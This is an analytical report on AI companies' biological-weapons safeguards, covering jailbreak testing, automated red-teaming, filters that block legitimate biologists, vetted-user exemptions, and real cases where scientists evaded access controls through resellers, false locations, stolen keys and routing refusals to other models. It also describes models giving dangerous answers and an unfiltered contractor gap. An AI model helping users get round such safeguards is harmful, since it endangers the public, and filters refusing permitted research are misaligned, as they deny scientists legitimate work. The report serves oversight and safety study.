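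UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of more than 30 leading systems, including models released up to October 2025. For certain kinds of malicious request, AISI's experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier. They still found weaknesses in every system they tested, and the strength of the safeguards varied between models. The institute did not set out to compare developers, so these findings cannot show whether Google's filters, for instance, are better or worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

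Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 indicated that UK AISI was also finding problems that other testers missed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the report, inferred that the institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. The difference may partly reflect access as well as skill, since bounty participants do not work with Anthropic's engineers in the same way. Either way, a month with few bounty reports is weak evidence that the filters have no serious weaknesses. Mowshowitz also doubts that UK AISI has come close to finding everything a capable attacker could.

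### Automated attackers

Until 2026, most estimates of how hard the filters are to defeat were based on how long people took to defeat them. Anthropic reported in a 19 October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap that an automated red-teaming system had outperformed its bounty participants.

Anthropic compared the automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological classifiers between April and September. The system and the bounty participants worked on the same eight questions against three generations of classifiers, giving 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of them and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic also judged the automated findings more substantial overall. It reached this goal before its target date of January 2027.

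The company can therefore attack a new classifier thoroughly before releasing it, instead of waiting months for outsiders to find the problems. This may also speed up the slow repairs, since engineers can check within days whether a fix has created another vulnerability.

The same result makes the older estimates less reassuring. Needing 50 hours of skilled work to find a jailbreak is a serious obstacle for someone working alone in the evenings. If software can do the searching, the attacker instead has to get the software and run it without being banned. Anthropic can run as many attempts as it likes against its own filters without that risk, but an outsider who ran an automated search against the public service would probably set off many flags, as UK AISI did when testing OpenAI's safeguards.

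The comparison also does not show how dangerous the automated findings are. Beating the best human entry is weak evidence of danger on a question where that entry was poor, and high scores on individual questions do not mean that one method works on all of them. Anthropic plans to publish a fuller account.

### Effort and security

Finding a jailbreak clearly takes more effort than it used to, but how much safety this adds depends partly on how long it took before, which a ratio does not show. If jailbreaking the weaker model in UK AISI's comparison had taken an expert 15 minutes (an invented figure), a 40-fold increase would mean ten hours. That would discourage a curious teenager but not a group planning to spend months on a weapon.

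Once somebody has spent 50 hours finding a universal jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes if the finder publishes or sells it. This is why Anthropic watches forums for jailbreaks and pays for reports of them. Its protection against novices, who could not find a jailbreak themselves, depends heavily on how long a published one keeps working.

The average of 50 hours covers only the four people who succeeded in the public challenge and leaves out the hours spent by everyone who gave up. A randomly chosen participant would have needed far more time on average, and many might never have succeeded. But a company's filters also have to stop the most capable attackers, and if enough people try, someone will be as good as those four.

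Eight questions are a small sample. If they were a random selection from everything an attacker might need to ask, then at the usual 95% level of confidence, a method that got answers to all eight could still fail on up to 31% of the remaining questions, and one that failed on all eight could work on up to 31%. The real uncertainty is larger because Anthropic chose the questions deliberately. Sharma and colleagues found that some questions are much easier than others to get past the filters, so a real project might depend on questions that are easier or harder than those in the test.

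Because the set of questions is fixed, bounty participants know which eight count and can spend weeks on them. This tests the filter harder on those subjects but gives participants no reason to look for gaps elsewhere. Anthropic relies on outside experts and its own evaluations to check whether the classifiers cover the right subjects. If the company has misjudged which information a weapons project needs, the bounty will not reveal the mistake, even if the filter blocks every attempt on the eight questions.

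Bounty programmes mainly test the filters against people willing to cooperate. Participants register, sign an agreement and let Anthropic monitor and learn from everything they try. Someone who wants to keep using a jailbreak will do none of this, and someone who wants money may sell it elsewhere. Anthropic recognises that the programme could fail if a universal jailbreak sold for more than the bounty on the black market, and it has contractors look for signs of such sales. The programme is also a poor model of a state weapons programme, which could employ a team of full-time specialists and would not need a $45,000 incentive.

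Some of these differences make the filters look worse than they are. Testers often have a grader, inside information, and accounts that nobody will ban, and a real attacker usually has none of these. A novice who could not judge the answers would be in a much worse position than the winners of the public challenge. So the tests probably overstate the danger from a lone beginner who has to find a jailbreak without help, and are much less informative about a patient, well-funded group.

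Red-teaming results also hold only while the filter is running. Anthropic sends identical test prompts through the different cloud services that host its models, to check that the filters block the same content on each. This check covers only the routes the company thinks to include. The gap Constantin reported in the filtering of contractors' conversations lasted eleven months. Anthropic had written in its 2025 safeguards report that it expected periods without working output classifiers to be rare, and that such a period would be worse than one in which a universal jailbreak was available.

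## Blocked biologists and exemptions for vetted users

Making a filter harder to get around often blocks more people who have no wish to misuse the model. In June 2026, a patient asking about a blood test and a virologist working on a vaccine could both get their answer from an older model instead of Claude Fable 5. A more accurate filter could let the patient's harmless question through, but it would still block the virologist's, because the answer might also help someone make a weapon. To give the virologist the better model, Anthropic has to check who is asking and relax the filter for that person.

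### What the new filter changed

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The filter's safety margin, meaning the probably harmless requests it blocked as a precaution, included everyday health questions and school biology. The rewritten classifier of 7 August narrowed that margin and cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. Anthropic expected people to notice the difference mainly when asking about symptoms or lab results or when studying biology, and expected healthcare professionals to get more help with clinical work.

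Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

The 85% cut is therefore an average over people with very different experiences. Suppose the old filter caused 1,000 fallbacks, 900 on everyday questions and 100 on dual-use research (these numbers are invented). An 85% cut leaves 150 fallbacks. If the new filter still flags all 100 research requests, only 50 of those fallbacks are on everyday questions. The general public would see 94% fewer fallbacks, while the researchers would see no improvement.

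Anthropic does not count those 100 research requests as errors either. It defines a false positive as a block on something outside the area the filter is meant to cover, and a vaccine developer's question about virology is inside that area. The false-positive rate could therefore fall to zero while the filter still kept every virologist from using the company's best model.

Anthropic argues for starting with a broad filter because the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months. Programmers would then have had to wait too, and biologists would have kept using Opus 4.8, as they did under the filter. The broad filter therefore left biologists little worse off than a delay would have. The revised classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, roughly as long as the delay might have lasted.

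The broad filter looks worse for biologists when compared with releasing Fable 5 under the narrow filter that Anthropic had used on earlier models, which would have given them nearly all of the new model's help from the first day. Anthropic no longer trusted the narrow filter, because its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. It also cited the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, in which the agencies judge that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. The broad filter was justified if the extra material it blocked would have helped such a programme a good deal, but Anthropic did not estimate how much that material would have helped.

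### Complaints from scientists

*It blocked us at 'hello'* quotes a bug report about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, filed by Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. He reported that nearly every session switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 at the start, even one in which he had typed only "hello!". He added that this session contained no files or other material that could have set off the filter. A greeting contains no biology, so this looks more like a fault than an overcautious judgement about science.

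Other users filed similar reports. The article puts the number of Claude users at 18 to 30 million, so a problem affecting 1% of them would reach at least 180,000 people. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a quick backlash from AI researchers after they learned that a model promoted for drug discovery would send questions about biological and chemical research to an older model. These complaints are good evidence that the filter hindered legitimate users, but not of how often it hindered a typical biologist.

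A scientist may also fail to notice that the model has changed. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, explains that Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Fable 5 testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. A biologist who runs a long analysis has the same problem, because two models of different ability may have produced parts of one result. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, advises research groups to record the exact model, the time and any fallback, and to repeat important analyses.

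Biologists can lose a lot when filters send their requests to a weaker model. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5, the version with fewer filters, on subjects where the filters do not act, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. In a blind comparison of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus models about 80% of the time. Its protein designers also said that Mythos 5 had made parts of drug design about ten times as fast, although some of that gain might have been possible with Opus 4.8.

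Anthropic's results for the later Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest a smaller loss. On a set of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Fable 5.2, the same model with the public filters, scored 74.6%. The gap may be small because the fallback works well or because few of the tasks involved biology that Anthropic blocks. On a test of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, tested without its safeguards, scored 82.6%. Anthropic listed no score for Fable 5.2 on that test. A gap of 2.5 points would matter little to most laboratories, but the public can use Opus 5.5 only with its safeguards on.

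### What fallback counts leave out

Counting only fallbacks misses the outright refusals that developers get when they have not set up a fallback. A research group that built its own tools could therefore have many requests refused, none of which would appear in the count.

A drop in fallbacks during live use can also mislead. If half the virologists gave up on Fable 5, virology fallbacks would fall by about half even though the filter had not changed. The 85% figure avoids this problem because Anthropic measured it in testing, but its reliability depends on how closely the test requests resemble what people really ask.

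The counts don't measure the value of the work that a block interrupts. A fallback that delays a student by one minute counts the same as one that leads a scientist to drop a promising idea. The counts also don't record what the user did next. A blocked scientist may have got a good answer from Opus 5, a colleague or another company's model, in which case the block did little damage to the research.

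The harm avoided is equally uncertain. Anthropic's usage policy states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, and since nearly everyone who triggers a filter is harmless, thousands of blocks might not include a single attempt to make a weapon. The benefit of stopping an attacker would also depend on whether that person could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's announcement of the revised classifier gives no figure for how often it misses requests it should catch. The 85% is therefore evidence of greater convenience, while the evidence that safety did not suffer is Anthropic's less specific assurance that the classifier still generally works on harmful and dual-use research.

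Specialists could get better measurements by taking a random sample of blocked questions, getting answers from both models and judging how much the difference would have mattered to a legitimate project or to a dangerous one. Companies could also compare laboratories they admit early to a trusted access programme with similar laboratories still waiting, which would come closer to measuring lost research.

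### Who gets trusted access

Anthropic's own staff could use its strongest models for biology while most other scientists could not. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported results with Mythos and Opus models and said that life science research tasks were "currently blocked in our most capable model". The company called an access programme for scientists one of its highest priorities.

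When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said that some biomedical researchers and companies would be able to join a biology programme "in the coming weeks". In September, IntuitionLabs still described the resulting Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards for approved cybersecurity and life science work. By November, Anthropic was inviting life science researchers to apply for advanced capabilities. General users therefore got the new model without delay, but many specialists waited about three months or longer for the biological abilities that set it apart.

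In June, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry filters for these researchers. It now says the programme gives them looser biology safeguards instead, so some restrictions remain. The looser safeguards are available on Opus and Sonnet models as well as on Mythos.

Anthropic published its general approach to vetting in 2025. It checks by hand whether an organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies and how well it protects information. In November 2025, Anthropic added criteria for judging whether an organisation's activities, or its plans for Claude, could substantially increase the risk of harm. This matters because a legitimate institute may still do research that Anthropic considers dangerous.

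According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on their organisation's behalf. The planned research must fit the organisation's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, genomics, public health, regulatory work and supervised teaching. The programme covers OpenAI's general models, and organisations that want its most capable models for biology apply separately for access to GPT-Rosalind.

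The form also asks customers to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as regular access reviews and background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for insider threats. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can end the access at any time, and most customers must cover the costs if someone breaks the terms and a third party makes a claim.

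According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, vetted institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but help towards weapons is still blocked. OpenAI also admits there that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers".

Google DeepMind also has a trusted access programme, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, which reprints a Financial Times report. The article does not give the programme's entry requirements, but it mentions a Google DeepMind team, under Dawn Bloxwich, that investigates suspicious activity on the company's models.

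Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an audience in June that pharmaceutical companies already have protocols for handling dangerous biological material and that "we can piggyback on those protocols", according to The Irish Times. Relying on these protocols is sensible where they exist and saves an AI company from inventing its own biosafety system, but it favours large organisations. OpenAI's form has no obvious place for an unaffiliated researcher, and a small start-up may not have the staff to monitor insider threats.

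Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered scientists 10,000 free or cheaper Claude subscriptions but did not present them as exemptions from the filters. A discount does not solve the problem of filters blocking biologists.

### The exemptions of February 2026 and the risk from insiders

The best public figures on exemptions predate these programmes. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that one major life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the real-time classifiers. Apart from government users, all other exemptions together covered a few hundred people. That one company therefore held well over 90% of the available commercial exemptions, though Anthropic did not report how many its employees were using.

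Anthropic does not require classifiers for Claude Gov, its product for government users on classified American networks. Users need a Secret or Top Secret clearance and must work from approved locations on isolated networks. Anthropic set no limit on their number beyond its available computing capacity, and noted that millions of people hold such clearances. Far more people could therefore become exempt in principle than are counted in the commercial figures.

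These exemptions are deliberate, unlike the gap that left contractors' conversations unfiltered, but they carry a similar danger. An employee with bad intentions does not need a jailbreak and may have laboratory skills and access to equipment that a novice lacks. If AI mostly amplifies existing expertise, as Filippa Lentzos believes, the people an unfiltered model could help most are among the vetted biologists.

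The number of exempt people matters even if almost all of them are trustworthy. If one employee in 100,000 would try to misuse the model in a given year, a company with 10,000 exempt employees would have about a 10% chance of exempting at least one such person, and a company with 1,000 would have about a 1% chance. The rate is invented, and trying is much easier than succeeding, but the example shows why a company should not exempt people who don't need an exemption.

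Anthropic tightened its exemption rules on 19 November 2025. Before then, a large organisation could get an exemption for everyone. Anthropic still reviews the organisation's security as a whole, but since that date it has exempted only employees who can show that they need it. The change also helps against theft, because a thief now needs an access key that belongs to an exempt employee, whereas a key stolen from any department of a fully exempt organisation could get the thief past the filters. Even so, a ceiling of 10,000 at one company leaves many keys to protect.

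Partial exemptions further limit the damage. The exemptions that Anthropic reported in February removed the real-time classifiers' restrictions on a model's output altogether. OpenAI's special access keeps some filtering in place, and Anthropic's newer programme apparently does too. An insider or a thief would then get more help with dual-use research but would still have to defeat the remaining filters to get help with the parts closest to a weapon. However, those filters may also block questions from some legitimate specialists, such as people who develop defences against these weapons.

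Companies also keep records of what exempt users do. Anthropic keeps records of Mythos traffic for 30 days, then deletes them in almost all cases, and it logs every time an employee looks at them. Thirty days is long enough to notice a burst of suspicious requests, but a weapons project would probably take months. Unless something raises an alarm early, the first conversations will be deleted before later ones make their purpose clear.

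Drug companies have good commercial reasons to keep details of unreleased products off someone else's servers. Anthropic is developing a system for such customers, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that automatically checks conversations stored on the customer's own infrastructure. That would remove one obstacle to monitoring confidential research, but it would leave the records with the organisation whose employee might be under suspicion.

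OpenAI's 24-hour rule has a related weakness, because a customer can report only what it notices. If someone misuses an exemption for work that closely resembles the approved project, both the employer and the AI company may see no reason to investigate.

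## What has been found in real use

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. These were the first cases of possible biological misuse that an AI company has made public, and they also centred on work that closely resembles legitimate research. A month before that report, Anthropic had disclosed that its biological filters had not covered about 50,000 contractors for eleven months. Tests before a release cannot show who will use a model or whether the company will apply its filters everywhere.

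### Five research projects

Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries. It says they got around its restrictions on access from certain countries and tried in other ways to disguise what they were doing.

| Research | What pointed to a problem | What the user got | Claude models |
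|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | A classifier blocked a grant application; the researchers planned to work at a military institute | Nothing on the blocked application; later, editing of research results | Version not given |
| Bird flu and its adaptation to mammals | A hidden location and identity | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing | Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 |
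| Poxviruses | An account with links to a network Anthropic had already banned | A complete grant application in about an hour | Opus 5 |
| Animal venoms | A hidden location; a state-supported programme | A catalogue of toxins and software for optimising them | Version not given |
| Redesign of toxins | A hidden location; a national programme | Design work on a computer and progress reports | Version not given |

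In the chikungunya case, the classifier worked as Anthropic intended and blocked every exchange about a funding application for gain-of-function research. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties and is dual-use. Anthropic investigated further because the application described the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute.

Anthropic found a platform that sold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. When Claude would not answer a sensitive question, the platform sent it to another company's model. In May, Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network behind them, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform again under new identities.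 Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology questions elsewhere. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

The filter worked, and the project still got some help, though not the help first requested. The ban delayed the operator by a few days. Some of the platform's traffic also ran through a service that does not retain conversations, which leaves investigators little to examine. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives one practical reason for Anthropic's move to 30-day records. Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised customer accounts, and it caught several of them only by comparing many requests over time.

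The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic thinks the project was at a very early stage, but that the group probably had physical access to the virus. The company estimates that Claude gave mainly clerical help with data, study design and ideas.

The poxvirus account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had Claude write a grant application, from the central hypothesis to the statistics. The classifiers let this through because the project's stated aim was to weaken a virus. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would be useful to someone who wanted to strengthen one.

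The venom and toxin projects had largely medical aims, such as new painkillers. Anthropic was worried because some of the venom compounds derive from toxins under export control, and because international assessments had raised concerns about work on such toxins in the country concerned. The researcher in the other toxin project asked Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports. The request looks suspicious, but scientists also withhold details to protect unpublished or confidential work.

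Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. The same work done in a permitted country would not have broken those rules. The bans therefore show that Anthropic can sometimes detect a hidden location, but not that it can detect dangerous toxin research. Its classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic designed it to keep known weapons of catastrophic potential away from novices.

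The users in all five cases had training and belonged to institutions, and some had laboratories, so they are closer to the skilled teams in CB-2 than to the novices whom the ASL-3 filters target. It is hard to say how much Claude added to what they could already do. Writing an application in an hour instead of several weeks saves a scientist time, but it doesn't speed up the experiments.

Asking the scientists about their motives might not settle the matter either, because they can be honest about a project and still be wrong about its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. In practice, the company makes the judgement by itself. The Indian Express reports that John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is among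 those concerned that AI companies have to decide what counts as safe use without government oversight or public input.

### Older models and narrower filters

The bird flu researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, Claude Haiku 4.5. Both belong to what Anthropic calls its weakest class of models and have lighter safeguards than its leading ones. Anthropic says the researcher had to use weaker models because the classifiers on its stronger ones reliably block this kind of research. That is plausible, although people also choose small models because they are cheaper.

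If Anthropic is right, the filters limited the quality of the advice but did not stop the project. This resembles the fallback on Fable 5, except that the user switched models. This limit protects the public only as long as the least protected models remain poor at biology. Sonnet 4 had already improved novices' plans in Anthropic's trial, and Haiku 4.5 had come close to the threshold on a long virology task. Small models improve with each generation, so a company that keeps lighter filters on them will eventually offer, with little protection, the abilities that once led it to protect a large model.

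Anthropic used lighter safeguards, with filters aimed at novices, for 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 because its tests found them well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It says it can no longer give that assurance about today's models.

The poxvirus application shows how much the filter on Opus 5, a current model, allowed. By August, Opus 5 was also Fable 5's fallback, so a user whom Fable 5 refused could probably have got the same application from Opus 5.

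Anthropic found no biological misuse on any Fable or Mythos model. This is weak evidence of how well Fable 5's broader filter works, because Anthropic discovered or banned the users in four of the five cases in May 2026, before the public could use Fable 5.

### The search of 30 days of activity

Anthropic chose the five cases as notable examples, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate of misuse. It also ran a broader search, covering 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, and found about 35 separate research efforts.

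Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, described all 35 projects as potentially concerning. Anthropic described them more mildly, saying that most were ordinary civilian science and some had notable potential for dual use, but it didn't say how many. The difference matters because 35 worrying projects in a month would suggest that such projects were arriving regularly, while only three or four would mean that scientists in these countries mostly want Claude for the same reasons as scientists elsewhere.

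Because the search started from institutions, it could find a virologist at a state laboratory but would probably miss a lone attacker with no affiliation or a scientist who had hidden their affiliation. It therefore provides evidence about state-linked research, but hardly any about the novices with science degrees who worried Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic concludes that scientists connected to states of concern routinely get around its access controls, often knowing that their work could be used for harm. It does not take the cases as a sign that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

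### Eleven months without filters

The largest known failure of Anthropic's biological filters was on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers for use in training. The new classifiers blocked nothing there from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with them, until April 2026, so no jailbreak was needed to get past them. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Constantin reports that the vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

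The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers did not learn of traffic that would otherwise have made a classifier raise an alarm. A company that monitored the number of alarms would have seen none from this traffic, the same as if it had all been harmless.

Outside firms hired and vetted the contractors. Anthropic concedes that many of these firms could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers it worries about, and that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one.

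Anthropic still had transcripts, and it used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors had written during the period. Of the 1,197 transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to get harmful answers. The remaining 62 were conversations outside any such exercise and were the most likely to contain real misuse.

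Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 of the 378 test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse and only a handful of conversations that might count as dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world danger.

The reading of the 62 is somewhat reassuring. The test transcripts are less so, because an attacker hired as a tester would have had a perfect excuse for asking dangerous questions. Even if none of the 30 that staff read was suspicious, up to about 34 of the 378 could still have been, at 95% confidence. A reader who came across a suspicious transcript might also be unable to tell it from an honest tester's work.

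The result also depends on what Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic's newest classifiers refuse 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, working classifiers would have blocked about 66,500 of the contractors' exchanges, nearly all of them harmless. Sonnet 5 flagged far fewer transcripts, although one transcript can contain many exchanges. It may have been better at recognising innocent questions, or it may have flagged only the clearer cases and missed subtle ones. It also checked the contractors' messages without the model's answers, which can make a harmful exchange look harmless.

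Anthropic also argues that the conversations were mostly short, while it expects a weapons project to need sustained help. But a person can have many short conversations, and the contractors had time for thousands of exchanges each. Mowshowitz also disputes that a project would need sustained help. He argues that if it is stuck at one particular step, a single good answer might be enough. That would apply most to someone who already has the other skills, and a pool of 50,000 contractors is large enough to include a few such people.

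In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as "very low". It now says it did not consider the feedback platforms in that assessment, and it has changed the February rating to "low". It also says the discovery of the gap points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

That admission deserves more weight than the change from one undefined word to another. Mowshowitz says that if somebody told him they had got round Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had used a route where no classifier was on. Bounty hunters would not find such a route, because they attack the system Anthropic gives them.

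### Contractors with access to Mythos Preview

In a smaller incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public. The contractors' access had no biological classifiers that blocked content.

Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took the model or any customer data. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic checked the logs of the contractors' activity, and he thinks it unlikely that they were working on biological weapons. He would worry much more that somebody had used the access to copy the model's abilities into another model.

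Anthropic deserves credit for its quick response, but its own monitoring had not flagged the unauthorized access in the two weeks before the tip. During that time, people got past the restriction on who could use Mythos Preview, and there was no filter behind it. Withholding a model from the public therefore reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but the remaining access still needs filters.

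### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

When Anthropic published its five cases, it said it knew of no other private company that had shared evidence of possible biological weapons work on its platform. Constantin wrote in August, about the classifier gap, that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Two companies with similar products are unlikely to have had no such problems, so the lack of reports probably reflects what they looked for and chose to publish.

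OpenAI issues regular reports on misuse. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) introduces the February 2026 edition. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that the company had banned accounts connected with romance scams, Chinese law enforcement and influence operations, including one that tried to smear Japan's prime minister.

The public information about biological misuse of OpenAI's models came from journalists. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays a Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons since the summer of 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, yet OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating that autumn.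 Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

These users look more like the novices described in the companies' policies than Anthropic's scientists do. But hundreds of people are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and the group presumably includes thriller writers and people with a casual or morbid curiosity. "Poisons" also covers plans to harm one person, which is a different problem from a pandemic. Instructions that a student can follow also may not work. Even so, if the report is accurate, some people who asked openly for dangerous instructions got them from a model with several layers of protection.

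OpenAI suspended the accounts. It did not report any of the cases to the authorities, and the law did not require it to. OpenAI had said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it might notify the police in egregious cases. Its decision is consistent with that statement if it judged that none of the hundreds of cases was egregious, but outsiders cannot check that judgement.

Google has published information about attempts to copy its models. When Anthropic made its statement in September, Google had not published any cases of biological misuse that Google DeepMind's investigators may have found.

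### Estimating what nobody detected

A list of detected misuse shows that detection sometimes works, but not how much misuse was missed. A company that found seven dangerous projects among its users in a year would have had about 14 in total if it catches half of them, or about 140 if it catches one in twenty. A longer list the next year could mean more misuse or better detection.

A company can estimate how much dangerous research its classifiers catch by comparing their results with those of an independent search method. Anthropic's search by institution found 35 research efforts without relying on the classifiers. Specialists could pick out the dangerous ones and count how many the classifiers had also flagged, which would give a rough estimate of the share caught among state-linked scientists. The published cases suggest that this share would be low for toxins, where Anthropic designed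 the classifiers to let most research through.

Another way to test monitoring is to have people pose as attackers. The US Government Accountability Office did this in spring 2026 with four chatbots and scenarios that did not involve biology. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, possibly by mistake. Four companies are too few to estimate a detection rate. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the office acknowledged the tests did not support comparisons between chatbots. The public would learn more about monitoring from a larger test of this kind in biology than from another set of case studies.

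Even perfect monitoring by one company would miss what people do with other companies' models. OpenAI has found that people who misuse its models may use different models at different stages of their work, and the platform in the chikungunya case did this automatically. Anthropic saw the questions that reached Claude and could only infer what the other model had answered. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes a related point about hacking in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, which says that the most sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid being watched. The same is likely in biology, where a skilled team has more to lose from discovery. The cases that companies find are therefore likely to over-represent people who were careless or who saw nothing wrong in what they were doing.

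None of these disclosures describes an attack or a finished weapon, but this is weak evidence that the protections work. Suppose that without AI somebody would carry out a serious biological attack once every 20 years on average. The chance of no attack in the 19 months between May 2025 and December 2026 would be about 92%. If AI models had doubled the rate of attacks, the chance would still be about 85%, and if they had multiplied it by ten, about 45%. These rates are invented, but with any realistic rates, 19 months without an attack would still be weak evidence. Weapons projects also take months or years, so one that began with a chatbot in 2026 might not have led to an attack yet.

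Anthropic's August report considers it extremely unlikely that an outsider could get meaningful help with a weapon by taking over an AI agent that is exempt from the classifiers, using instructions planted in material the agent reads. As rud.is explains the argument, criminals who could reliably take over other people's agents would already be doing it on a large scale to get free use of expensive models, and no such operation is known to have succeeded. Thousands of people have a motive to steal computing power, whereas very few want to start an epidemic, so the lack of known large-scale takeovers is stronger evidence that this route is difficult than the lack of a biological attack is. The argument covers only that route, however. Resellers, false identities and stolen keys have all given people access that Anthropic did not intend them to have.

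## The argument that the protections are enough, and who checks it

Anthropic's case for releasing the models is that few people could get past the filters for long enough to build a weapon. The company never claimed that nobody would get past its controls, and people have. It set out this case in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and updated it in February 2026.

Anthropic's policy at the time required protections that "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic did not quantify this because it knew of no real-world statistics that would support a number. It read the requirement as meaning that it had to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone get a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. It rejected a stricter reading that would have required it to guard against every route or stop every attempt. No filter could meet that standard, but the looser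 one lets the company decide which routes are likely and which obstacles are significant.

Anthropic argues that a novice needs weeks or months of repeated help to make a biological weapon, so the main danger is a universal jailbreak that keeps the answers accurate. It says these jailbreaks are hard to find, rarely public and can be fixed, and that other ways of getting sustained help are even less likely. It concludes that its models add little to the risk of a catastrophe.

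### How much help an attacker needs

Anthropic's view of how long a project takes comes from biosecurity specialists and a workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic keeps the details of its threat model private, so outsiders have to judge that view on other evidence. The laboratory trial with novices gives it some support, since only about one participant in 17 completed the three central tasks in eight weeks.

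Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments may create a false sense of security if they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive. His case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes do work that specialists might expect to be too hard. But making an explosive is different from making a virus, and one success is little evidence of how many others would fail. Even if amateurs can learn the skills, a weapons project may still take months.

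A long project may not need repeated help. It can last a year and be stuck at only one step, which is why Mowshowitz thinks a single good answer might be enough.

This depends on how many obstacles the attacker faces. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project has five necessary steps, and a trained team has a 90% chance of success at each of the first four but only 5% at the last. One good answer that raises the last step to 50% would raise the team's overall chance from about 3% to about 33%. A novice with a 30% chance at every step starts with an overall chance of about 0.2%. An answer that raises one step to 90% would leave the novice's overall chance below 1%, and raising all five steps to 90% would bring it to 59%. Anthropic's premise therefore applies much better to the novices in CB-1 than to trained people who are stuck on one problem.

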